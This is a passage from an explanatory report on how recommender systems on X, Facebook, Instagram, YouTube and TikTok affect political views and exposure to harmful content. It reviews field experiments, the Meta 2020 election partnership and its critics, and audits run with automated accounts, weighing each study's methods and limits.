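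Checking whether the public code matches the live system requires access to X's servers. Musk said in July that X would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to make that comparison, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The comparison would be an important check, but it would not measure the feed's effects on users.

### The European Commission's inquiry

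The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 26 January, announced the extension of a case that the Commission had opened against X in December 2023. The case now covers whether X has properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including the effects of switching to one based on Grok. The Commission also opened a separate investigation into the Grok chatbot's functions on X.

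IT-Online reports that the suspected breaches concern Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which cover assessing and mitigating risks, and Article 42, which covers reporting. The Commission stressed that opening proceedings does not prejudge the result. The Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to gather more evidence through information requests, interviews or inspections, and could impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments. These announcements contained no finding about the recommender system. The Decoder notes that the Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches.

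The inquiry shows a limit of publishing code as a form of accountability. X could publish all its code and still have broken the law if nobody at the company had examined the new ranking's possible effects before using it on millions of people.

### What users say they want

Outside researchers have measured effects that cannot be determined from the code alone. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in mixed order, without knowing which feed each came from.

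The researchers reported differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
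| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feeling about the other side after a tweet | −0.17 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

People slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. At least for politics, this is evidence against the defence that ranking simply gives people what they want.

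Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side and about as many on their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more tweets available might get better results.

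The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, and those reactions may not last.

### Reordering the feed from outside

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour change how people feel about their political opponents. Science published the study in 2025. The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, and 1,256 completed the ten-day study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model looked for such posts. The server then sent back a reordered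 feed. This process added about three seconds to the first load.

The first three days served as a baseline. For the next week, one experiment moved the hostile posts far down the feed, and a parallel experiment added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. X did not give the researchers access to its stock of posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds.

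The researchers measured feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down raised warmth by 2.11 degrees on the day after the study, and adding them lowered it by 2.48. The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The effects are small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the reduction experiment. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes a chance result less likely. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

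Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement and argued that a platform could probably make this change without losing much engagement. Their data only weakly support that claim. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they viewed, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The study was too small to tell whether this doubling was real, and a company would care about far smaller differences. The study also covered only desktop browsers and people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

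### Switching the ranking on and off

X lets users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to compare the two feeds without reordering any posts. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, about a quarter of whom had used the chronological feed before the study.

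Turning the ranking on changed some political views. Among people who started on the chronological feed:

- 25.2% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.
- A positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points less common among those who moved.
- An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction.

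Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect. The group that had it turned off was about three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their hostility towards the other party.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. News organisations' share was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one. People newly exposed to the ranking began to follow more conservative activists. Those who turned it off kept following the same accounts, so much of what the ranking had introduced stayed in their chronological feed.

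This is a plausible explanation for the one-sided effect, but participants' starting feeds were not randomly assigned. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the effect, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The researchers mostly relied on participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents.

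### Why the results differ

The studies of Twitter and X can look contradictory until their comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | Compared with | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Chronological feed of people who never had a ranked one | April to August 2020 | Number of people that parties' posts reached |
| Milli and colleagues | The same person's chronological feed | February 2023 | Content, and reactions to each tweet |
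| Piccardi and colleagues | X's ranked feed in its usual order | Summer 2024 | Warmth towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed, by random assignment | July to September 2023 | Political views and accounts followed |

The studies appear to conflict most clearly on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues changed it within a week by reordering the feed, while Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect after seven weeks on a different feed. But the reordering cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91% and left most other posts alone. Switching between X's own feeds changed the amount of news, entertainment and activism together, and may have changed the amount of hostility in the feed much less. The worse feelings that Milli and colleagues recorded after individual tweets could also be real but short-lived. In the reordering experiment, changes in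 anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

Huszár and colleagues measured the combined audience of parties in several countries in 2020, and Gauthier and colleagues measured the mix of posts in American feeds in 2023. Both found an advantage for the right, but Twitter changed its owner and its ranking in between, so the results may have different causes.

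Using a ranked feed also affects what people later see in a chronological one, so the chronological feed is not a neutral baseline for them. In the 2023 experiment, seven weeks of ranking raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in users' chronological feeds by nine percentage points, because the users had followed new accounts. The comparison by Milli and colleagues may therefore understate the ranking's full effect. Twitter's holdout group was closer to a neutral baseline, although its members still got suggestions about whom to follow. A large study on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning ranking off, perhaps partly because its participants still followed accounts they had chosen while using ranked feeds.

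## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The experiment that turned off ranking on Facebook and Instagram was part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, the largest published collaboration between a platform and outside academics. For three months around the election, Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users, recorded what they saw and surveyed them about politics. Meta made the changes on its own servers, so the study did not need the browser extensions that outside researchers rely on. Science and Nature published the first four papers in July 2023, and the team planned at least ten more.

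### Who controlled what

The academics proposed the research questions and the designs. Meta had agreed to reject them only if they were illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023), a university account of work by Andrew Guess, who led two of the experiments. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a third experiment, states that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block any result.

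The team publicly registered its analysis plan before it had any data, so nobody could pick convenient outcomes afterwards. It also borrowed a stopping rule from clinical trials, under which it would end the experiment before the election if the changed feed affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

Meta paid for the project, which cost roughly $20–25 million according to *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* The academics took no money from the company and turned down temporary jobs there, which would have given them access to the raw data. So Meta's researchers, who were also co-authors, handled individual users' records. The academics checked the code and sometimes watched an analysis run on a shared screen.

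### Three changes to the feed

Each experiment compared a changed feed with Facebook's usual one. The samples below include both groups.

| Change | Sample | What participants saw | How they used the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | Time on Facebook fell by 21% |
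| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Fewer clicks and reactions |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | No significant change in time spent |

The chronological feed increased untrustworthy content but reduced hateful and intolerant content by almost half. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content rose because Facebook's ranking normally pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation.

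The drop in time spent surprised Dean Eckles, a researcher and former Facebook employee, who had guessed 8%. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) suggests that the effect grew over the months because people who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to return. If so, a test of a few weeks would have underestimated the drop.

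Removing reshares reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but it also left participants less informed about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations. Guess attributes the loss of knowledge to reshared content coming more often from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) cautions that this loss may not generalise to all users. The result is also weak evidence about the fix that Facebook's integrity staff had wanted, which targeted long chains of reshares and predictions of engagement further along them, because the experiment removed every reshare, including a friend's link to a newspaper article.

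For the third experiment, Nyhan and colleagues used a Facebook model that scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A Page or group gets the average score of its audience. The team classified sources at 0.4 or below as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. They then ranked everything from the participant's own side lower in the feed, including nonpolitical posts.

The average participant in the control group saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 92 in the treatment group. Most of the content that replaced these posts came from sources with no clear political leaning, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Content from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation fell from 0.76% of views to 0.55%. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

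The same paper reports that, among all adult US users, the median user got about half of their content from like-minded sources, but only a fifth of users got more than 75% from such sources. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, so even a large change in the feed altered only a small amount of political content.

### Attitudes, and what the studies could detect

None of the three experiments found a statistically significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) notes that every estimate was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. Nyhan and colleagues also found no significant effect on seven other measures, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims about the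 election. None of their 272 subgroup comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

These studies were sensitive by social science standards. The chronological-feed experiment could detect effects on affective polarization as small as 0.032 standard deviations (SD), and the like-minded experiment could detect effects as small as 0.019 SD. Both are far below the 0.2 SD that researchers commonly call small. But Cunningham also reports that affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD in 40 years, which is less than 0.03 SD a year. The chronological-feed experiment could therefore have failed to detect an effect equal to a year's growth in polarization.

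*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later reported a reduction of 0.027 SD after six months of altered feeds, in an experiment run without the platforms' help.

The studies measured effects on voting less precisely. Nyhan and colleagues planned for a sample that could detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice, but elections are often decided by less. In another experiment from the project, people stopped using Facebook for six weeks. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that the estimated shift in votes was 2.6%, which is enough to tip an election, but was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

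"No measurable effect" thus accurately describes the results on attitudes, but it is easy to misread as "no effect". Cunningham complains that the papers' abstracts did not include the sizes of the effects that the experiments had ruled out.

### Why tests on individuals miss effects on society

About half of the participants in the like-minded experiment got the changed feed, or roughly one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. A publisher with a million American followers would have had about 50 of them in the treatment group. The publisher could not have known who they were and had no reason to write calmer headlines for them. As with Facebook's own A/B tests of its 2018 ranking change, any shift in publishers' tone would have reached both groups alike.

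A similar problem arose because Facebook filled the changed feeds with posts written or shared by other people, nearly all of whom were using the normal ranking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to testing a power grid by raising demand at a few substations. The rest of the grid compensates, so the engineers wrongly conclude that high demand never causes blackouts.

Many participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiment, and changing the feed for three months may not have undone the effects of those years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a language app. People who stop using the app for a week do not forget the language, but that does not mean the app taught them nothing. The later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues fits this argument, since turning the ranking on shifted some opinions and turning it off did not. The surveys also came before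 the three months were over, and Cunningham estimates that participants answered after an average of about six weeks on the changed feed.

Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure cumulative effects over years. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they accept that an increase might have had a larger effect. People who had joined Facebook more recently responded no differently from long-standing users. This is some evidence against the idea that years of use had already fixed people's attitudes, though a test on people new to Facebook would be better.

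Cunningham's rough guess is that the effect on the whole country could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. Twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD, more than half of the growth in polarization since 1978. The experiments can therefore settle little about the country as a whole. Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarization was rising for two decades before social media existed, grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among groups that used the internet least, and has not risen similarly in many other countries.

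One remedy would be to give the same feed to whole networks of friends and relatives and compare those networks with others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had fully done this. Such an experiment would still not change the incentives of a national publisher whose readers are spread across many networks. To see how publishers respond, a platform would have to change the feed for a whole country or language, which would leave no random control group inside that market.

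These problems affect the findings on exposure much less. A company can use a test on individual users to learn whether a change shows them more untrustworthy posts, and it can act on the result without first proving an effect on polarization. It still has to know how the comparison feed worked at the time.

### The emergency measures

Around the election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory material. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes had altered the control group's feed in the middle of the chronological-feed experiment, and that the paper on the experiment had not reported them.

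Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on links shared on Facebook to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before. Guess's team had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference, so readers of the study by Guess's team could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking offers the same protection.

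If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, and the ranked feed contained 59 after the emergency measures had cut its total by 24%, the ranked feed would have contained about 78 without the measures (59 ÷ 0.76). Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%. This assumes that the measures applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. But the experiment had been running for almost six weeks by 3 November, which would make the correction smaller.

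The two teams also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while Guess's team counted all posts from users with at least two reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in false claims around the election may have inflated their estimate.

Outsiders know the details of only some of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One cut a post's distribution in proportion to the confidence score that Facebook's models gave it for hate speech or incitement, so a score of 40% meant a 40% cut. Others demoted news pages with low quality ratings or posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measure in early December,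 then brought both back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The comparison feed therefore probably changed at least twice during the experiment.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been open about the measures. The original study's researchers stood by their conclusions, saying that their results applied to the ranking in use at the time and that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the measures but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

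The authors' reply is partly fair, but a general warning is less useful than a dated list of changes, which would have let the team compare results before and after each measure. Although the researchers registered their analysis in advance, Meta could still change the feed they were studying. Bagchi and colleagues found no evidence that Meta did so to influence the study, but they warn that a platform could. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook has made news less visible since the 2020 study.

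### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours watching the project's meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that they should not be a model for others. He wrote that the academics were independent "by permission from Meta", and Times Higher Education quotes him as saying that such independence "is not independent at all".

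In an interview published by Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that Meta decided what kinds of experiments were possible. Meta let the academics study a chronological feed, but refused when some of them wanted to invent new ways of ranking the feed and test whether they reduced polarization.

The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for network data, showing who was connected to whom, and did not get it. After Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team was working with a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

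Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers first. Wagner's innocent explanation is that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. The first headlines were mostly good for the company. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research finding little evidence that its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought Clegg's statement went beyond the results, and said that no serious scholar blames social media alone.

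Guess told Princeton SPIA that the project was a successful example of how to produce credible evidence while protecting users' privacy. He and Wagner largely agree on the quality of the work, but they disagree about whether research this important should depend on a company's consent. Wagner has the better case, because Meta could decline to repeat the project, and Jackson reports that it had no such partnership for the 2024 election.

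Wagner wanted researchers to have raw data and company staff to have legal protection when they share what they know. He also warned that not every project should copy the academics' refusal of payment, because researchers in poorer institutions could not afford to work for years without it. A legal right to platform data, such as the one in the DSA, would let researchers see what a feed has shown without the platform's permission, but it would not by itself let them change the feed and measure what happens.

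## Auditing YouTube and TikTok with automated accounts

In a behavioural audit, outside researchers use automated accounts to vary the behaviour that a platform's ranking responds to, since they can't change the ranking itself. They don't need the platform's permission, and they know everything each account has done, which nobody can know about a real user.

### How an audit works

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested how TikTok treats people interested in divisive subjects. Their audit shows the usual steps:

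1. They created 68 accounts with stated ages of 18 to 24 and connected them through servers in the United States.
2. They gave most accounts a topic and a side, such as support for vaccination. Each account searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its side.
3. After a day's wait, the accounts scrolled through their "For You" feeds for up to an hour a day, in most cases for 15 days. A language model read each video's description and transcript. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two.
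4. The same language model labelled the videos, because the accounts had met more than 80,000 different ones. In a test against human labels, it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90% of the time.
5. The team compared accounts on opposite sides of each topic, and used cooking as a neutral subject.

The comparison follows the same logic as an A/B test, but it only works if the platform has detected the interest that the researchers tried to give the account. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu trained accounts to lean left or right and confirmed from the recommended videos that 17 of them had acquired the leaning. They then compared the comments that TikTok showed these accounts.

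### Noise and design choices

Two accounts that do the same things still get different feeds. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat several older audits, starting with a pair of identical accounts (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They compared videos by their hashtags, so two videos sharing 2 out of 10 hashtags counted as 20% similar. The two feeds were about 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in one of the older audits.

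A difference between one trained account and one control account may be due to chance. Researchers therefore run several copies of each account at the same time and measure how much the copies differ. They should calculate the margin of error from both the number of accounts and the number of videos, since a thousand videos shown to one account are not a thousand independent observations.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Using the strict hashtag measure, Mosnar and colleagues found that accounts in the United States were roughly ten times as similar to one another as to most accounts abroad. With a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common, similarity was 80–90% among the American accounts and around 65% between countries, so location seemed to matter much less.

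The team found another problem when it asked TikTok for the accounts' data under EU privacy law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website had the same gap, while likes and follows made in the phone app were recorded. Older audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. The algorithm may have changed, or TikTok may have ignored some of what the accounts did on the website. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a method for auditing the phone app instead, which is closer to how most people use TikTok.

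An audit's result can also depend on session length. In the same experiments, accounts that liked videos on certain subjects saw fewer of them at first and many more later. A shorter audit would have suggested that liking videos on a subject leads the platform to recommend fewer of them.

An account's location is hard to fake well. TikTok chooses videos by the country of the internet connection rather than the country in the profile, so most researchers route their accounts through servers abroad. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its accounts on computers inside the country and used each account only once, so that nothing carried over from one test to the next.

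Labelling may be the weakest step. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) compared four AI models' labels with native speakers' judgments of whether 300 videos were harmful. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.42 when given eight frames of each video along with the text, and 0.17 when given only the text. Newer models may do better, but people also disagree about whether a video is harmful.

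### YouTube: the algorithm or the user?

For years, critics accused YouTube of leading viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Haroon and colleagues tested this in an audit first released as *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022). They trained each automated account on videos of one political leaning, then recorded the videos YouTube showed on its homepage and in successive "up next" recommendations. Audits of this type found that accounts that blindly follow recommendations get ideologically biased ones.

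Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that such a result cannot show what the recommender system causes, because a person who ignored every recommendation might have watched videos that were just as partisan, or more so. They also objected that some audits had fed automated accounts far more extreme material than any real person watches.

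The researchers took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each of 125 histories, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", each followed a fixed rule instead: take the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

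The team scored videos by the political leaning of their channel and calculated:

user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched

The gap was positive for all three rules, meaning that people's own choices were more partisan than YouTube's recommendations. The team estimated the basic gap at 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos was 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Following the recommendations made little difference for people who mostly watched centrist videos, but led to clearly more moderate viewing for heavy viewers of far-right videos.

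In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pulls passive viewers towards the extremes, at least in 2023. It is weaker evidence that viewers' own preferences are responsible for what they watch. The real people's histories must have included videos YouTube had recommended to them, so the "preference" in the formula is partly a product of earlier recommendations. The rules also leave out a viewer who always picks the most partisan of the 30 sidebar videos. YouTube could make its average recommendation more moderate and still recommend plenty of partisan videos to such a viewer.

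Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. Nobody can test the older version now. The researchers also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and their panel did not cover phones.

More recent work on YouTube is narrower in scope. Pecher and colleagues cite a large audit of YouTube Shorts, the platform's short videos, which started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election. The recommendations quickly shifted to entertainment and other non-political subjects. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a test of whether reading news articles on other websites changes a person's YouTube homepage.

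Some audits are out of date by the time they appear. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) covers YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, more than four years earlier. Its accounts had no viewing history and followed four autoplay recommendations without watching the videos, so the audit shows what YouTube recommends to new users.

### TikTok and the 2024 US election

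TikTok suits this method better than YouTube because its users mostly watch whatever comes next. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the best-known audit of its political recommendations. A preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure. Every week from the end of April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Nine accounts watched up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos in a day, nine watched up to 400 Republican-aligned videos, and three watched neither. For the next six days, the accounts watched whatever the "For You" feed showed them.

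The team matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and compared the same number of videos from both. Three language models classified the videos by majority vote, using transcripts. Only about a quarter of the recommendations had transcripts, but the team found a similar partisan mix in a sample of videos without them.

The researchers give the main results in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, their own account of the project:

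- Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did.
- Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side.
- Attacks on their own party made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

Popularity does not seem to fully explain the skew towards Republican videos. The team built 48 models to predict the skew from likes, comments, shares and follower numbers, and the actual skew was larger than predicted in all of them. The same group had reported a left-leaning skew on YouTube in 2023, so it does not seem to find a right-leaning skew in every study.

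The training videos are a more serious weakness. The team matched the two sets of channels by popularity, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. TikTok may have learned, for example, that one group of accounts liked influencers and the other liked official statements. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and say they cannot tell whether the skew was designed or emerged from how people use TikTok.

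The automated accounts also behaved unlike ordinary people, who don't join TikTok and watch 400 partisan videos on the first day. The team surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. This is consistent with the audit, but people's memories of their feeds are unreliable, and the survey can't confirm the size of the skew.

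Pecher and colleagues did not find this skew a year later. In September 2025, their left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both got mostly videos from their own side, in similar numbers. In January 2026, four more accounts watched videos from both sides equally, and TikTok showed them many more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. Four accounts is a very small sample, and the researchers suspect that political events at the time affected the result. But the two audits together suggest that the 2024 skew was not a fixed property of TikTok.

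The later audit also found large differences between subjects. Each of these topics had eight accounts, which had all watched 25 videos about it before the test began:

| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

The accounts also watched any cooking video they were shown, and for every topic except politics, cooking eventually dominated the feed. TikTok may have been suppressing subjects prone to misinformation. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because hashtags about vaccines were about as common as those about US politics. But accounts that didn't watch cooking videos might have seen very different feeds over the same two weeks.

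### Accounts registered as minors

Several teams have tested whether TikTok protects accounts with a stated age of 13, but their results conflict, largely because they labelled videos differently. Saffari and Pierri cite a 2025 audit by Eltaher and colleagues, who labelled videos by hand. In that audit, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram all showed harmful content significantly more often to accounts with a stated age of 13 than to those with a stated age of 18.

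*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared ten accounts set up as 13-year-olds with ten set up as users just over 18, all registered in Italy, and reported little difference between the groups. A language model, given only the videos' descriptions, classified less than 10% of the feed as harmful for either group, though two of the youth accounts reached about 14% and 25%. When the researchers searched for terms related to harm, the share rose to about 28% for both groups.

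Their hand-labelled sample gave a different result. Three Italian speakers checked 50 videos from each group, half of them from searches, and judged 26 of the adult videos and 15 of the youth videos harmful. They judged only 59% of the videos that the language model had called harmful to be so. The sample is small, but it suggests that TikTok may have been filtering the younger accounts and that the automatic labels were too inaccurate to detect it.

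Saffari and Pierri ran a larger audit between December 2025 and April 2026, with three accounts for each of four ages in France, Italy and Sweden. These are the shares of videos that their model judged harmful when the accounts only scrolled:

| Country | Age 13 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

Each figure is based on roughly 150 labelled videos, so the margin of error is about 7 or 8 percentage points, not counting labelling errors. "Harmful" is also a broad label covering 13 categories, the most common of which was sexually suggestive content, which TikTok allows for adults. In Italy and Sweden, 13-year-olds' accounts got less of the material that TikTok restricts to adults than older accounts did, so the age limits seem to have some effect. But the 13-year-olds' accounts did not get less of the material that TikTok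 bans for everyone. In Sweden, it made up about 15% of what they were shown, the highest share in the audit.

Search was less protective. When the accounts searched for words such as "casino", "blood" and "lose weight", 35–56% of the results were harmful. Between 24% and 35% of the results for 13-year-old accounts were videos that TikTok restricts to adults, nearly the same share as for adult accounts. The feed returned to normal after the searches.

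These accounts moved to the next video after a second or less. That gave TikTok almost no watch-time information to personalize their feeds, so the audit measured something close to the feed of a brand-new user. It cannot show what happens to a teenager who lingers over dieting videos for weeks.

TikTok has a separate restricted mode for younger children in the United States. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) reports that 83% of the mode's content was not aimed at children and that some videos were inappropriate. The 83% does not measure danger, because a video that is not aimed at children may still be harmless to them.

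### Checking TikTok's explanations

TikTok has offered users a short explanation of why it recommended a video. Because researchers know everything an automated account has done, they can check whether such an explanation is true. Mousavi and colleagues did this with accounts that liked, shared, followed or did nothing. As mentioned earlier, some of TikTok's explanations referred to comments that the accounts had never made. Others were too general to check, for example that a video was popular in the user's country.

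A real user who saw the false explanation might assume they had forgotten leaving a comment. Solarova and colleagues call it circular validation when auditors rely on such explanations to judge the platform. They add that the explanations had disappeared from TikTok by the time they wrote their paper, so nobody could repeat the test.

### How many people see this?

A behavioural audit can show how a recommender system responds to a given pattern of behaviour. One well-documented case is enough to show that a platform will recommend self-harm videos to a 13-year-old's account. But an audit cannot show how many real users behave like the test account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit finds that lingering over dieting videos fills 40% of an account's feed with them within a week. The result would be the same whether 1% of a platform's 10 million teenage users linger like this, which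 would affect 100,000 people, or 0.01% do, which would affect 1,000.

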